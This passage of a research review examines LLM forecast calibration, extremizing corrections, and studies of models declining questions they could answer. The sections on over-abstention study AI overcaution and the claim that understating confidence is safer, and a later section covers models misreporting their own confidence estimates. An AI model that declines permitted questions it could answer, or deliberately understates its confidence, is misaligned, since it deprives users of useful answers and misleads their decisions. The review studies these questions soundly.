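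Most of the gain doesn't depend on the supervising model, though the supervisor may account for some of it. Log-odds extremizing, applied directly to the ten runs without a supervisor, reached a score of 0.1085. The complete system scored 0.1076, and the supervisor alone scored 0.1125.

Alur and colleagues compared the system with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, whose median forecast scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The small correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, although that lead is small enough to be chance.

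The largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is largely because the correction moves a 75% forecast by 12 points but a 55% forecast by less than 4, and a forecast that is already confident and correct has little left to gain. The gains show that the outcome o3 considered more likely happened more often than it forecast in these ranges, but not that o3 hedged more there than elsewhere.

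### What averaging does without any hedging

Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten runs, and an average can be too close to 50% even when every forecast in it is calibrated. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) saw this in a tournament where about 2,000 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Pushing the group's average away from 50% improved its Brier score, and they proposed two explanations for why this helped.

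One reason average forecasts stay too close to 50 percent is random error. Forecasts near 0 or 100 percent have little room to become more extreme, so random error pulls their average towards the middle. It shouldn't affect the median if as many forecasts land too high as too low.

But the median was also too moderate, which led Baron and colleagues to their other explanation, missing information. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each sees a different, independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each says 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 70%, the average and the median are also 70%. But the two clues together give odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. Events that the pair puts at 70% therefore happen 84% of the time, even though neither forecaster hedged. Multiplying the log-odds by 2 corrects this exactly.

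Baron and colleagues stress that the individuals made no error, since each gave the right probability for what they knew. They look underconfident only if someone reads their numbers as confidence in the group's forecast.

Baron and colleagues measured how much correction real forecasts needed by finding the constant that gave the best Brier score on 80 two-option questions. They did this separately for people who rated themselves as more expert and less expert on each question.

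| Forecasts combined | Best constant | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed less correction than the means, as the random-error explanation predicts, but still needed a good deal. The experts' forecasts needed less correction than the others', which makes sense if the experts were missing less information. These gains are somewhat overstated because the constants were chosen to fit the same 80 questions used to measure them. Baron and colleagues also found cases in other data where the best constant was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

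#### How much of the o3 result is averaging?

Random error between runs probably explains little of the gain for o3. If this error had pulled the mean far towards 50%, the median should have scored clearly better, but the two scores were nearly equal (0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median).

Missing information is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share. Ten runs of o3 have the same training and search tools and differ mainly in what they look up, so they should need less extremizing than a panel of people with different sources.

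Alur and colleagues instead found that the best constant was larger for their system (2.27) than for the superforecasters' median (1.72), which combined about eight people per question. A constant of 2.27 turns a forecast of 70% into 87%. This comparison is the best evidence in their work that o3's own forecasts stay too close to 50%, since shared information should have made the system's constant smaller than the superforecasters'.

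This is still weak evidence of hedging. Fitting the constant instead of using √3 improved the system's score by only 0.0005, so constants of 1.7 and 2.3 fit the data almost equally well. And if the median forecast of expert humans needs a constant of 1.72, much of the correction isn't specific to language models. Alur and colleagues didn't report how the correction affects a single run of o3, which would have tested for hedging without the effect of averaging.

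Failed runs can also pull an average towards 50%. Murphy's system, which averages five runs, records 50% when a run fails, for example because of a network error. If the other four runs give 95%, one failure lowers the average to 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead lowers it only to 91%. A study that records missing forecasts as 50% will find forecasts somewhat too close to 50% even if the model is calibrated.

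### A correction that made forecasts worse

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later tried the same correction on forecasts from GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model with web search. The team overlaps with the one behind the o3 study, and they chose √3 because of that study's claim about hedging. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, in contrast to the 6% improvement found with o3. They didn't test whether the worsening could be due to chance.

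The result suggests that if GPT-5.1's forecasts were too close to 50%, the error was too small to justify a correction this strong. It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident, because a forecast of 70% for events that happen 74% of the time is slightly too moderate, and changing it to 81% still makes it worse.

The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
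|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions | About 15% | 50% |
| Forecast before the correction | Average of ten runs | Apparently a single run |
| Brier score before and after | 0.1140, 0.1076 | 0.1517, 0.1542 |

Averaging is the most likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that the input to the correction is an ensemble mean, but the starting score of 0.1517 is the score of their single runs, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

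Random error can make single forecasts too extreme but their average too moderate, so the two can need opposite corrections. In the earlier example of a forecaster with noisy reports, the single reports were far too extreme, and extremizing would make them worse. But for events with a 75% chance, the reports averaged 70%, which an extremizing constant of about 1.3 would correct.

GPT-5.1's runs seem to have been noisy. When several forecasts of a question are averaged, the Brier score of the average is lower than the mean score of the individual forecasts by exactly their variance. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the score by 0.010, so a typical run was about 10 percentage points from the average for its question. For o3, single runs scored 0.1182 and the average scored 0.1140, which implies a typical distance of about 6.5 points.

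Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs reduced this error to 11 points. Applying the √3 correction to single runs increased it from 22 to 27, so the correction amplified inconsistencies along with any real information.

The mix of questions may also have contributed. If extremizing helps on questions from data series and hurts on those from prediction markets, giving the market questions half the weight would make extremizing look worse. Murphy found such a difference in a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database.

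The √3 correction also can't fix forecasts that are too high or too low across the whole range, an error that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calls over- or under-prediction. If a model forecasts 65% for events that happen 55% of the time, the correction raises the forecast further. Shrinking all of GPT-5.1's probabilities towards zero improved its Brier score to 0.1498, which hints that it over-predicts.

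The prompt is a less likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If this warning had any effect, it should have made the model hedge more and the correction more useful.

Applying the correction to GPT-5.1's ten-run averages would show how much averaging matters. Yuan and colleagues had all the forecasts they needed to do this, but they reported the averaging and the correction only separately.

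### Other evidence from 2026

Murphy also tested Platt scaling on his own system, using 400 ForecastBench questions. He found no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though each forecast combined five runs and averaging should have made extremizing more useful. The forecasts don't seem to have been too extreme either. In a separate test, he fitted a rule that could move a forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed, and the best version of the rule left the forecasts unchanged.

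Preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, showed small gains from Platt scaling. The gains were about twice as large when the model couldn't see the prediction market's price. Murphy's explanation is that the price already gives the model a well-informed starting point, which leaves less to correct.

The underconfidence on DBnomics questions is weak evidence about language models, because in the system Murphy describes, a statistical model calculates those forecasts from past data and the language model only submits them. Murphy chose this design because the language model had struggled to interpret the raw figures.

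Platt scaling can also improve scores for reasons other than forecasts being too close to 50%. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted Platt scaling improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129, a much larger gain than o3's, but it also raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, as it usually does, extremizing alone can't change it, because multiplying log-odds never moves a forecast across 50%. The fitted correction must then also have shifted the forecasts up or down, so the better score doesn't show whether they were too close to 50%.

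*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four systems, based on Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, on the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident, in that the results they gave the highest probability happened more often than they forecast. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude.

The four systems mostly picked the same winners in the same matches, so the fact that they all erred in the same direction is weaker evidence than it sounds. If favourites happen to do well in one tournament, every calibrated forecaster will look underconfident. That seems to have happened here, because the favourites also did better than the bookmaker's odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, or about 10%. With only 104 matches, the margin of error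 on the share of correct picks is about 9 points, roughly the size of the systems' errors.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the averaged match forecasts of seven models. The calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in some ranges. If the models had been individually calibrated and had drawn on different information, their average should have been too close to 50%. Either the models drew on much the same information, or they were somewhat overconfident individually and averaging offset the error.

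## Declining questions the model could have answered

A model that can say "I don't know" may say it about questions it would usually have answered correctly. Whether this is over-abstention depends on the minimum chance of being right that makes an answer worth giving. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating that minimum in the question, using the quiz rule behind the Brier-log hybrid.

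### The threshold rule

Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

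Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would earn about 20 points by answering them all. If it underestimated that chance as 60%, it would expect to lose 60 points by answering, so it would decline them all and score 0.

An earlier preprint by the same team, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above 67%. A prompt that copies this wording would therefore instruct a model with a 70% chance of being correct to decline, even though answering would score better on average.

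Most tests of language models effectively set t to 0. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give a little. If a wrong answer loses no points, declining a question lowers the expected score even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore reward guesses, which makes widespread over-abstention somewhat surprising. Some developers do penalize errors. The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is the threshold rule at t = 0.5.

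### Doubt or a high standard

A model that declines a question it would get right 80% of the time may estimate its chance at only 60%, or it may estimate its chance correctly but answer only when the estimate is above 90%. The refusal looks the same in both cases.

A refusal may also have nothing to do with doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals were about copyright.

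Stating the threshold for answering in the prompt is one way to tell whether a model declines questions out of doubt or because its own threshold is high. If the model still declines questions that it would get right much more often than the stated threshold requires, a stricter threshold of its own is a less likely explanation, though the model might be ignoring the instruction. The other way is to make the model answer the questions it declined and measure how often it is right.

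The two tests work best together. If a model declines 200 questions at a stated threshold of 75% and then gets 170 (85%) of them right, it should have answered them. If it gets 100 (50%) right, declining was correct on average, although the 200 may include some questions it knew well. Finding those requires asking each question repeatedly. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question to estimate how often it would be right.

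Stating a threshold also changes the prompt, and models can be very sensitive to wording. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave open models evidence and varied how the prompt stated an earlier claim about the answer. With neutral evidence, Gemma declined 32 percentage points less often when the prompt stated the claim confidently in the assistant's own voice than when it included no claim. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss declined 41 points more often and Qwen3.5 declined 21 points more often. Nemotron almost never declined under any wording.

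Some of the increase in declining when the user insisted may come from the scoring. The insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim, and if the model replied that it couldn't, the study counted that as declining. That reply can be reasonable when the evidence is neutral. Results from a single prompt are also weak evidence of how cautious a model is in general.

### How often current models decline, and what they would have got right

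Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without mentioning scoring, and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count. They ran the same comparison on two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
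|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

The wrong and declined shares for the first four models were calculated from published scores rounded to two decimals, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

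GPT-5-mini declined almost two thirds of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the newly answered questions right, so declining them was the better choice, on average, at any confidence threshold above about 10%. Even if the whole gain came from questions it had an 80% chance of getting right, those questions would make up only about 7% of the test.

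GPT-5-mini arguably declined too few questions. When it wasn't told to guess, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. At a threshold of 50%, it would have scored about −5 points per 100 questions, slightly worse than declining everything. o4-mini would have scored −56, although it answered a larger share of all questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did.

Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the questions, and its score rose about 9 points when it was told to guess. That suggests it would have got roughly a quarter of the declined questions right, compared with 55% of those it answered on its own. These numbers fit a 50% threshold for answering quite well. Claude declined too much for someone willing to accept answers with a 20% chance of being right, but few people looking up a fact would want answers that unreliable.

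#### With the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues also stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. They used an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original points.

The models declined more often as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 50%, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

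At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models declined too few questions. Their scores were negative, so each would have done better by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, this means their answers were right less than 75% of the time on average. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The models might instead have adjusted too little for the penalty on wrong answers, but underconfidence can't explain the result.

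An outside check for doubt can make a model decline more questions. Kalai and colleagues generated two answers to each question, asked the same model whether they agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. When Gemini 3 Pro was told nothing about scoring, this lowered its wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also its right answers from 71% to 61%. About a third of the withheld answers had been right. The check raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 at a threshold of 50%, but at a threshold of 20% it would have withheld too many answers.

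### Multiple-choice tests with an option to decline

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) makes the clearest claim of over-abstention. The study tested models on logical deduction with and without an "Unknown" option. On the FLD test, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of the answerable questions right when it had to answer. With the option, it chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of these answerable questions.

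At least 45% of the questions the model declined were ones it had previously answered correctly. Even if it chose "Unknown" on every question it had got wrong, which is 38.1% of the total, it must also have chosen it on another 31.3% of the total that it had got right.

In both of the study's logic tests, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises or contradicts them. Without the option to answer "Unknown", a model that guesses between the two will be right half the time. When the study removed that option and reran the questions that models had needlessly declined, the models answered about 66% of them correctly. This is better than guessing, so the models often had some information about the answer.

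Whether the models should have answered depends on the threshold. At t = 0.5, answering with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.32 points on average, so declining was too cautious. At t = 0.75, answering loses 0.36 points on average, so declining was correct. The study concludes that this kind of declining is independent of what the model knows, but a recovery rate of 66% doesn't establish that for a model with a moderately high threshold.

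"Unknown" is also an ambiguous label in a logic test. A model may choose it to mean that the premises don't settle the question, and it can be confident in that answer even when it is wrong. Replacing the label with "I don't know the answer" would show how much of the effect comes from doubt. The task may also affect how often models choose "Unknown". In the study, three frontier models chose it on 39% to 69% of answerable questions in FLD, which needs long chains of formal deduction, but on only 15% to 22% in FOLIO, which states its premises in ordinary language.

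#### The newest models

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to decline. It asked each question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place.

| Models | Declined when the right answer was present |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
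| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

The lowest and highest abstention rates both belong to OpenAI models, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how cautious it is. Astra's 63% rate also doesn't prove over-abstention, because the model may have been unable to answer the questions it declined. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are a reason not to judge by the rate alone. Testing Astra on the same questions without the option to abstain would show whether it could have answered them.

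The questions with no right option are more informative, because a model that knows an answer should notice when it is missing and decline. But removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, about 5 on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of the eight models. The rate depended much more on which model was answering than on whether a right answer was available.

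This means Astra still picked an option on at least a quarter of the questions that had no right answer, even if its increase was the largest of the eight. If it also knew many of the answers it declined to give, it declined too many questions it could have answered and too few that had no right answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked an option on at least 88% of the questions with no right answer, so its low rate of declining isn't a strength either.

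### Teaching a model to decline

Refusal-aware fine-tuning trains a model on examples of admitting ignorance. In its simplest form, a developer asks the model questions with known answers, finds the ones it gets wrong, and trains it to express doubt or say "I don't know" on those. R-Tuning (2024) is one such method, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites it as a predecessor.

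The way a developer labels training examples can cause over-abstention. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If the developer checks one attempt at each, about 200 questions will be labeled "I don't know", and the model will learn to decline a fifth of the questions of a kind it usually answers correctly. If the developer instead checks ten attempts per question and applies the label only when fewer than half are correct, about six of the 1,000 will get it. But this method sets the threshold for answering at roughly 50%, regardless of what the eventual user needs.

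A natural measure of the damage, which researchers sometimes call over-conservativeness, is the share of the questions a model got right before training that it declines afterwards. This measure can exaggerate the damage. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 right, and declines all 1,000 after training. The measure would be 100%, even though the model was correct to decline every question at a threshold of 50%. A fair measure has to count how often the model was right on each question over several attempts, as in the forced-answer test.

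Developers have also tried reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and lets the model decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that these methods train the model to a single risk tolerance, so it can't adapt when a user wants more or less caution. For example, a fixed penalty of 3 trains a model to answer only when its confidence is above 75%. That model will seem too cautious to a user who would accept answers at 50%, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

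Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by putting the threshold in the prompt during training, but reported that the model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 study proposes a method meant to overcome this problem, so that the model itself decides when to answer at each stated threshold. Tan and colleagues instead train a model to report calibrated confidence, which requires an outside rule to turn the number into a decision.

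### Why one model declines both too much and too little

A model that is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others will wrongly decline some and wrongly answer others if it uses one confidence threshold for all of them. In Michael and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's average confidence was 79% on reading comprehension, where it got 93% right, and 86% on logic problems, where it got 36% right. If it applied an 80% threshold to those averages, it would decline all the reading questions and answer all the logic problems. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a 4-point penalty for a wrong answer, it would miss out on about 65 points per 100 reading questions and lose 220 per 100 logic problems. A lower threshold would lead it to answer the reading questions, but it would still answer the logic problems too.

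Ni and colleagues found a real case in 2024 with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They asked the models to answer each question and add "certain" or "uncertain", which amounts to a forced-answer test because the model answers even when it has doubts. Some questions asked for the parent of a celebrity. Others asked for a child of that parent, which is the same fact in reverse but much less common in print. These percentages follow from their published shares:

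| Model | Question | Said "uncertain" | Right when "uncertain" | Right when "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Instruct | Name the parent | 36% | 37% | 65% |
| GPT-Instruct | Name a child | 60% | 3% | 35% |
| ChatGPT | Name the parent | 23% | 41% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | Name a child | 56% | 1% | 29% |

ChatGPT was right more often when it was "uncertain" about a parent than when it was "certain" about a child. If it had declined whenever it was uncertain, at a threshold of 35% it would have declined too often on parents and too rarely on children.

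Ni and colleagues define "conservativeness" as the share of all answers that are "uncertain" but right. On ordinary search questions, it was 2% to 8% across four models, while 30% to 53% of answers were "certain" but wrong. Conservativeness can't exceed accuracy, so it will always be low on hard questions. It was below 2% for both models on the questions about children, partly because they got few right. The share of "uncertain" answers that were right is easier to compare with a threshold.

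Doubting an answer is also a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on several kinds of unanswerable question, including maths problems with missing information and questions about events after a model's training data ended. Recall, the share of these questions that a model declined, ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on another set, MediQ. Larger models were hardly better on average.

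Knowing more didn't reliably help either. Models that solved more of the maths problems were also better at declining the ones with missing information, but on questions about events after their training, models that got more answers right were worse at declining. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, the benchmark results also show that training models to reason can make them worse at declining. Much of that training uses problems whose answers a program can check, which may teach a model to treat questions as answerable, though this is speculative.

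These failures don't rule out over-abstention elsewhere. Recall counts only the questions a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would score perfectly.

The format of a test also matters. ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test had no option to decline, and Anthropic's models almost never refused, expressing doubt through lower confidence instead. The Arctic questions did have that option, and Anthropic's models declined more than a third of the questions that had a right answer. The two tests used different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a model may express the same doubt as low confidence on one test and as a refusal on another, and only the refusal leaves the user without an answer.

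## Whether understating confidence is the safer error, and whether it is dishonest

ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that the underconfidence they found on unknowable questions is preferable to overconfidence in most deployments, but they don't calculate the costs. The usual argument for this view is that a wrong answer someone trusts does more harm than a right answer someone ignores. Since no model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence should then err on the low side.

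### A user with a threshold

Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a right answer, loses 2.33 units by acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing by ignoring the answer. This user should act only when the chance that the answer is right is above 70%. Trusting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad for the user as ignoring a right one, so the premise of the argument for caution holds.

If a model is right 80% of the time but states 60%, the user ignores all of its answers. Acting on 100 of them would have gained 80 units and lost 46.7, so the user misses out on 33.3 units, or 0.33 per answer. If the model is instead right 60% of the time but states 80%, the user acts on everything. Over 100 answers, the user gains 60 units and loses 93.3, a net loss of 0.33 per answer, the same size as the missed gain.

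The two errors do equal harm because the user who ignores the first set loses four right answers for every wrong one avoided. In general, if the true chance of a right answer is p and the threshold is t, a stated confidence on the wrong side of the threshold causes a loss of |p − t|/(1 − t), whether it is too high or too low. A misstatement that doesn't cross the threshold does this user no harm.

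A user's threshold for acting already accounts for the loss from a mistake, so a model that lowers its stated confidence for the same reason counts that loss twice. If the model takes 20 points off every figure, a user with a 70% threshold will act only when the true chance of being right is above 90%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost 9 units instead of 2.33. Users who face larger losses can raise their thresholds themselves, but they can't correct for a discount they don't know the model has applied.

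A model usually serves many users with different thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that averaging these users' losses gives a proper scoring rule for any mix of thresholds. So no group of users who take a model's stated confidence at face value would do better, on average, if that confidence were understated.

The mix of users affects how much loss each error causes. If a right answer is worth the same to everyone and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss follows the Brier-log hybrid. For these users, understating confidence causes less loss than overstating it, although an accurate figure is still better.

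### When the stake grows with confidence

Some users choose how much to risk, and risk more when they are surer. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, use this to make a stronger case for caution. Their example is a self-driving car that sets its speed by the probability that the road is clear. A risk level of ξ gains ξ if the road is clear and loses ξˡ if there is an obstacle, where l controls how fast the losses grow. If the probability of a clear road is c, the best risk level is

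(c / (l(1 − c)))^(1/(l − 1)).

With l = 2, this simplifies to c/(2(1 − c)), which rises steeply as c approaches 1. The table covers the case where the true probability is 98%.

| Probability the car uses | Risk level | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| 98% | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| 99% | 49.5 | −0.5 |

Understating the probability by one point costs 1.4 units, while overstating it by one point costs 12.5, about nine times as much.

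The best figure is still 98% if the system can report it exactly. Lowering the estimates helps only when they contain errors. If they are randomly one point too high or too low, the average outcome in this example is 5.1. Lowering every estimate by one point raises the average to 10.4, but lowering them by two raises it only to 9.1. The best reduction is therefore about as large as the error.

Allikivi and colleagues lower a model's confidence more when there is less data. For each prediction, they use the outcomes of similar predictions that the model scored no higher to calculate a lower confidence bound on the true probability. If 196 out of 200 such predictions were right, the estimate is 98% and a standard one-sided 95% bound is about 95.5%. They developed this method for binary classifiers, not language models, and considered only probabilities of 90% and above. The method gives little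 support to a shortfall as large as the 12-point average that Michael and colleagues found on reading comprehension.

The example also shows why "err low" is a poor general rule. If the model reports an obstacle with 80% confidence when the true chance is 98%, the car will treat the road as 20% likely to be clear instead of 2%, and will drive faster. On any two-option question, understating confidence in one answer overstates confidence in the other, so the safer direction to err depends on which mistake does more harm.

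Some measures nevertheless treat underconfidence as harmless. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes a risk measure that flags overconfidence but stays low for underconfident answers. In one of its simulations, the risk stayed low even though answers given at 49% confidence were right 70% of the time. A developer who used only this measure would see no reason to correct the model's underconfidence.

### What people do with a model's confidence

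These calculations assume that users believe the figure and compare it with a threshold, but many users don't. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. They generally overestimated that chance and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token-based confidence.

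If users trust models too much, lower stated confidence might bring their trust down to the right level. The experiments offer some support for this. People were much less confident in an answer after explanations that began with "I am not sure" than after ones that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". But a model that hedges every answer lowers trust in its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

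The researchers simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The matched wording didn't make people's own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. They went along with the model in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. So someone with no better source of information can do worse by ignoring even a doubtful answer.

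#### Confidence set too low or too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of understated and overstated confidence in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI system's suggestion and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence varied by group.

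| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Both errors removed roughly 40% to 45% of the benefit, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. This is good evidence that understating confidence is harmful. However, accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the experiment doesn't test decisions where some mistakes are far more serious than others. The AI in the experiment gave short suggestions about photographs, and people may treat these differently from a language model's fluent explanations.

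Only 12 of the 42 people who saw understated confidence recognised the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice question. About three quarters then recognised the error, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less. Those with the underconfident AI still rejected too much good advice, and the results didn't improve significantly. Developers therefore can't assume that warning users about understated confidence will let them correct for it.

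Other users trust advice too little. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. They told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. After participants saw the advice, their average accuracy was between 74% and 77% on each task, so they would have done better by always following it.

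Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled how people respond to advice, then used the model to raise the confidence displayed with it. People's final answers improved. The researchers concede that this can mislead users, and they don't propose using it in practice.

The result may be partly due to the added confidence correcting underconfidence in the advice, which would have made it more accurate. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and such averages are often too close to 50%. Vodrahalli and colleagues called the advice roughly calibrated because its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, but ECE doesn't show whether advice is overconfident or underconfident.

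#### Doubt doesn't always lead to checking

The argument for caution also assumes that a user who sees low confidence will check the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Showing uncertainty for the whole output made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing it for relations within the output had the same effect, and people also clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking for themselves.

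Reducing people's trust in language models is also easier than helping them judge when to trust the models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

A developer who lowers a model's expressed confidence through wording has even less control over the effect. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. After they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for that level of confidence, only 1,622 sentences still had at least three ratings. Careless raters account for some of this, but people clearly differ in how much doubt they hear in the same phrase.

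### Misjudging and misreporting

A model that states 60% confidence but is right 80% of the time may have underestimated its chance of being right, or it may have estimated 80% and reported less. The calibration gap is −0.20 in both cases, but the model misreports its estimate only in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of the model's estimate other than the confidence it states.

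Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use the model's consistency as evidence of its confidence. They sample 20 more responses to the same question and measure what share of them support each claim in the original response. They then compare this share with how decisively the model worded the claim. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average difference between the two.

Suppose 12 of a model's 20 responses support a claim, and claims like it are right 80% of the time. If the model expresses 60% confidence, it is underconfident, but its stated confidence matches the share of its responses that support the claim. If 16 responses support the claim, 60% is lower than both that share and the accuracy rate.

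Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that the confidence expressed in a model's wording mostly matched the consistency of its answers poorly. Methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy could make the match worse. However, their score doesn't distinguish understatement from overstatement. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of what a model estimates, because a model may give the same wrong guess every time.

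#### An accuracy signal inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with binned accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

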